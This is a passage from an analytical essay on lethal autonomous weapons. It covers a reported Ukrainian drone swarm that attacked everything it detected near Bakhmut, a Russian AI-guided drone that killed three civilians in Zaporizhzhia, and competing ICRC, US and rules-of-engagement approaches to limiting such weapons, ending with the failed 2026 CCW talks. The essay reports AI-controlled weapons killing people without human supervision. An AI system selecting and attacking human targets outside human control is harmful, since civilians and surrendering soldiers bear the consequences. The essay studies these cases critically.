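This is true whenever p is above about 4%, but if the other possibility is an airliner with 290 people on board, p has to be above about 85%. The calculation shows why a default that suits a warship in an empty ocean would be reckless near an airport, although the law doesn't reduce to this calculation. If the example drone holds fire, by contrast, other forces may still be able to destroy the launcher or shoot down its missiles before they reach the port.

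### The swarm near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian forces had used ten fully autonomous quadcopters near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), the drones flew several kilometres to a designated area before switching to what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could see the drones' video and that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

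This is the account of one senior figure in the industry, whose company makes drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially has no weapons in service that select and engage targets by themselves. Weapons that work without a data link may also leave no video or operator logs. His public description therefore does not establish that the test happened as he said.

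If the account is accurate, the choice of area almost entirely determined what the drones would attack. The commander limited the place and the number of drones, and their batteries limited the time, but the drones would attack almost anything they detected. Such a crude target profile is acceptable only if everything in the area is a lawful target. Careful reconnaissance might have ruled out the presence of civilians, but it could not have ruled out that soldiers would be wounded or try to surrender once the attack began.

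The ICRC doubts that any autonomous weapon could reliably recognise people who are surrendering. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look like one about to shoulder it. Governments disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk. The ICRC also says that using swarms that can't recognise surrender may violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

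### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August, the operators had directed the drone to that station, and its software was to choose the final target. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching any tanks.

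The evidence is better than for Bakhmut, though it comes mainly from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary, reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The computer in the drone that struck the city wasn't encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and code, which they said showed the types of target it would attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products. But the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

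The deaths and the hardware are well established, and the drone was probably flying without an operator. It is less clear what the software had selected, if anything, when the drone exploded. The drone may not count as autonomous under the American definition, because it was semi-autonomous if the tanks at one chosen station are a "specific group" of targets that an operator selected.

The Russian mission was narrow by most of the measures in the example rule, with one small location, a short final approach and a single type of target. The fatal obstacle was apparently a building, which is a qualification in McCarthy's original sense because it kept the action from succeeding. The narrow limits did not protect anyone, because people were close to the target, and reaching the tanks might have killed even more of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for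 New Rules*, wrote that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they had also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone could have foreseen that civilians would be present.

### Three proposals for setting the limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, in situations without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use and require effective supervision, or self-neutralisation where necessary. These limits would have ruled out both Ukrainian cases before launch. They would probably rule out the example mission too, because a drone that needs a condition about nearby hospitals is likely to be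 flying among civilians. But an enemy could then protect a launcher from autonomous weapons by driving it into a town, where the attacker would have to use other weapons.

American policy leaves more to commanders. The Pentagon's directive requires limits on time and area, realistic testing and senior review, but it doesn't set the limits or confine weapons to particular types of target. This leaves room for weapons and missions that nobody has thought of yet, and realistic tests can reveal obstacles that nobody listed. But the directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" human judgement. Small Wars Journal points out that "appropriate" is unclear when the enemy is jamming communications, and recommends that the Pentagon specify when humans may be out of the loop.

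Vestner's case for regulating military AI through ROE is strongest where limits depend on local or recent facts. ROE can name a particular bridge as off limits, which no treaty can do, and a commander can tighten them an hour before launch. ROE could also include all of the ICRC's limits, so the two proposals are compatible. But governments write their own ROE, often in secret, and can loosen them under pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the rules. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ban didn't prevent the test.

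The table applies the three proposals to a drone that has lost its link and is searching for launchers.

| Unlisted condition | ICRC limits | US directive | ROE for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees walk past the launcher | Unlikely, because the mission must avoid places with civilians | Depends on the area the commander chooses | Unlikely if the rules exclude roads and villages |
| The launcher's crew surrenders | Remains | Remains | Remains unless the drone can recognise surrender |
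| The drone's own army has captured the launcher | Less likely on a short mission | Less likely if the commander sets a short time limit | Removed if the drafters learn of it before launch |
| A ceasefire begins during the flight | Less likely on a short mission | Less likely if the commander sets a short time limit | Remains unless the drafters know the date |
| Four strikes together cut off a hospital | Removed, because the mission can't take place in a town | Remains unless the commander considers the strikes together | Removed if the rules put one bridge off limits |

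Surrender is the hardest condition to remove because it can happen wherever there are enemy soldiers. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not remove it, since the drone is aiming at the launcher, not the crew standing next to it. An operator watching through the drone's camera might see their raised hands and stop the attack. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may sometimes require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets an operator intervene in this way, if one is available.

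### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2026 the CCW's expert group produced draft rules. According to the ICRC, the draft would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if users can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions.

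These provisions would deal with many obstacles that testing can reveal. But the draft lacks a ban on targeting people, and drafters removed an earlier rule that limited targets to military objectives by nature, so the draft does not settle the cases of the surrendering soldier and the bus that is back in civilian service. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objected that once the enemy jams a drone, only the instructions given before launch matter for liability, so its operators might escape responsibility for what it does while out of contact.

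The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final text.

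The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. For at least the next two years, each government will largely decide for itself how narrow a mission must be before a weapon may choose its own targets.
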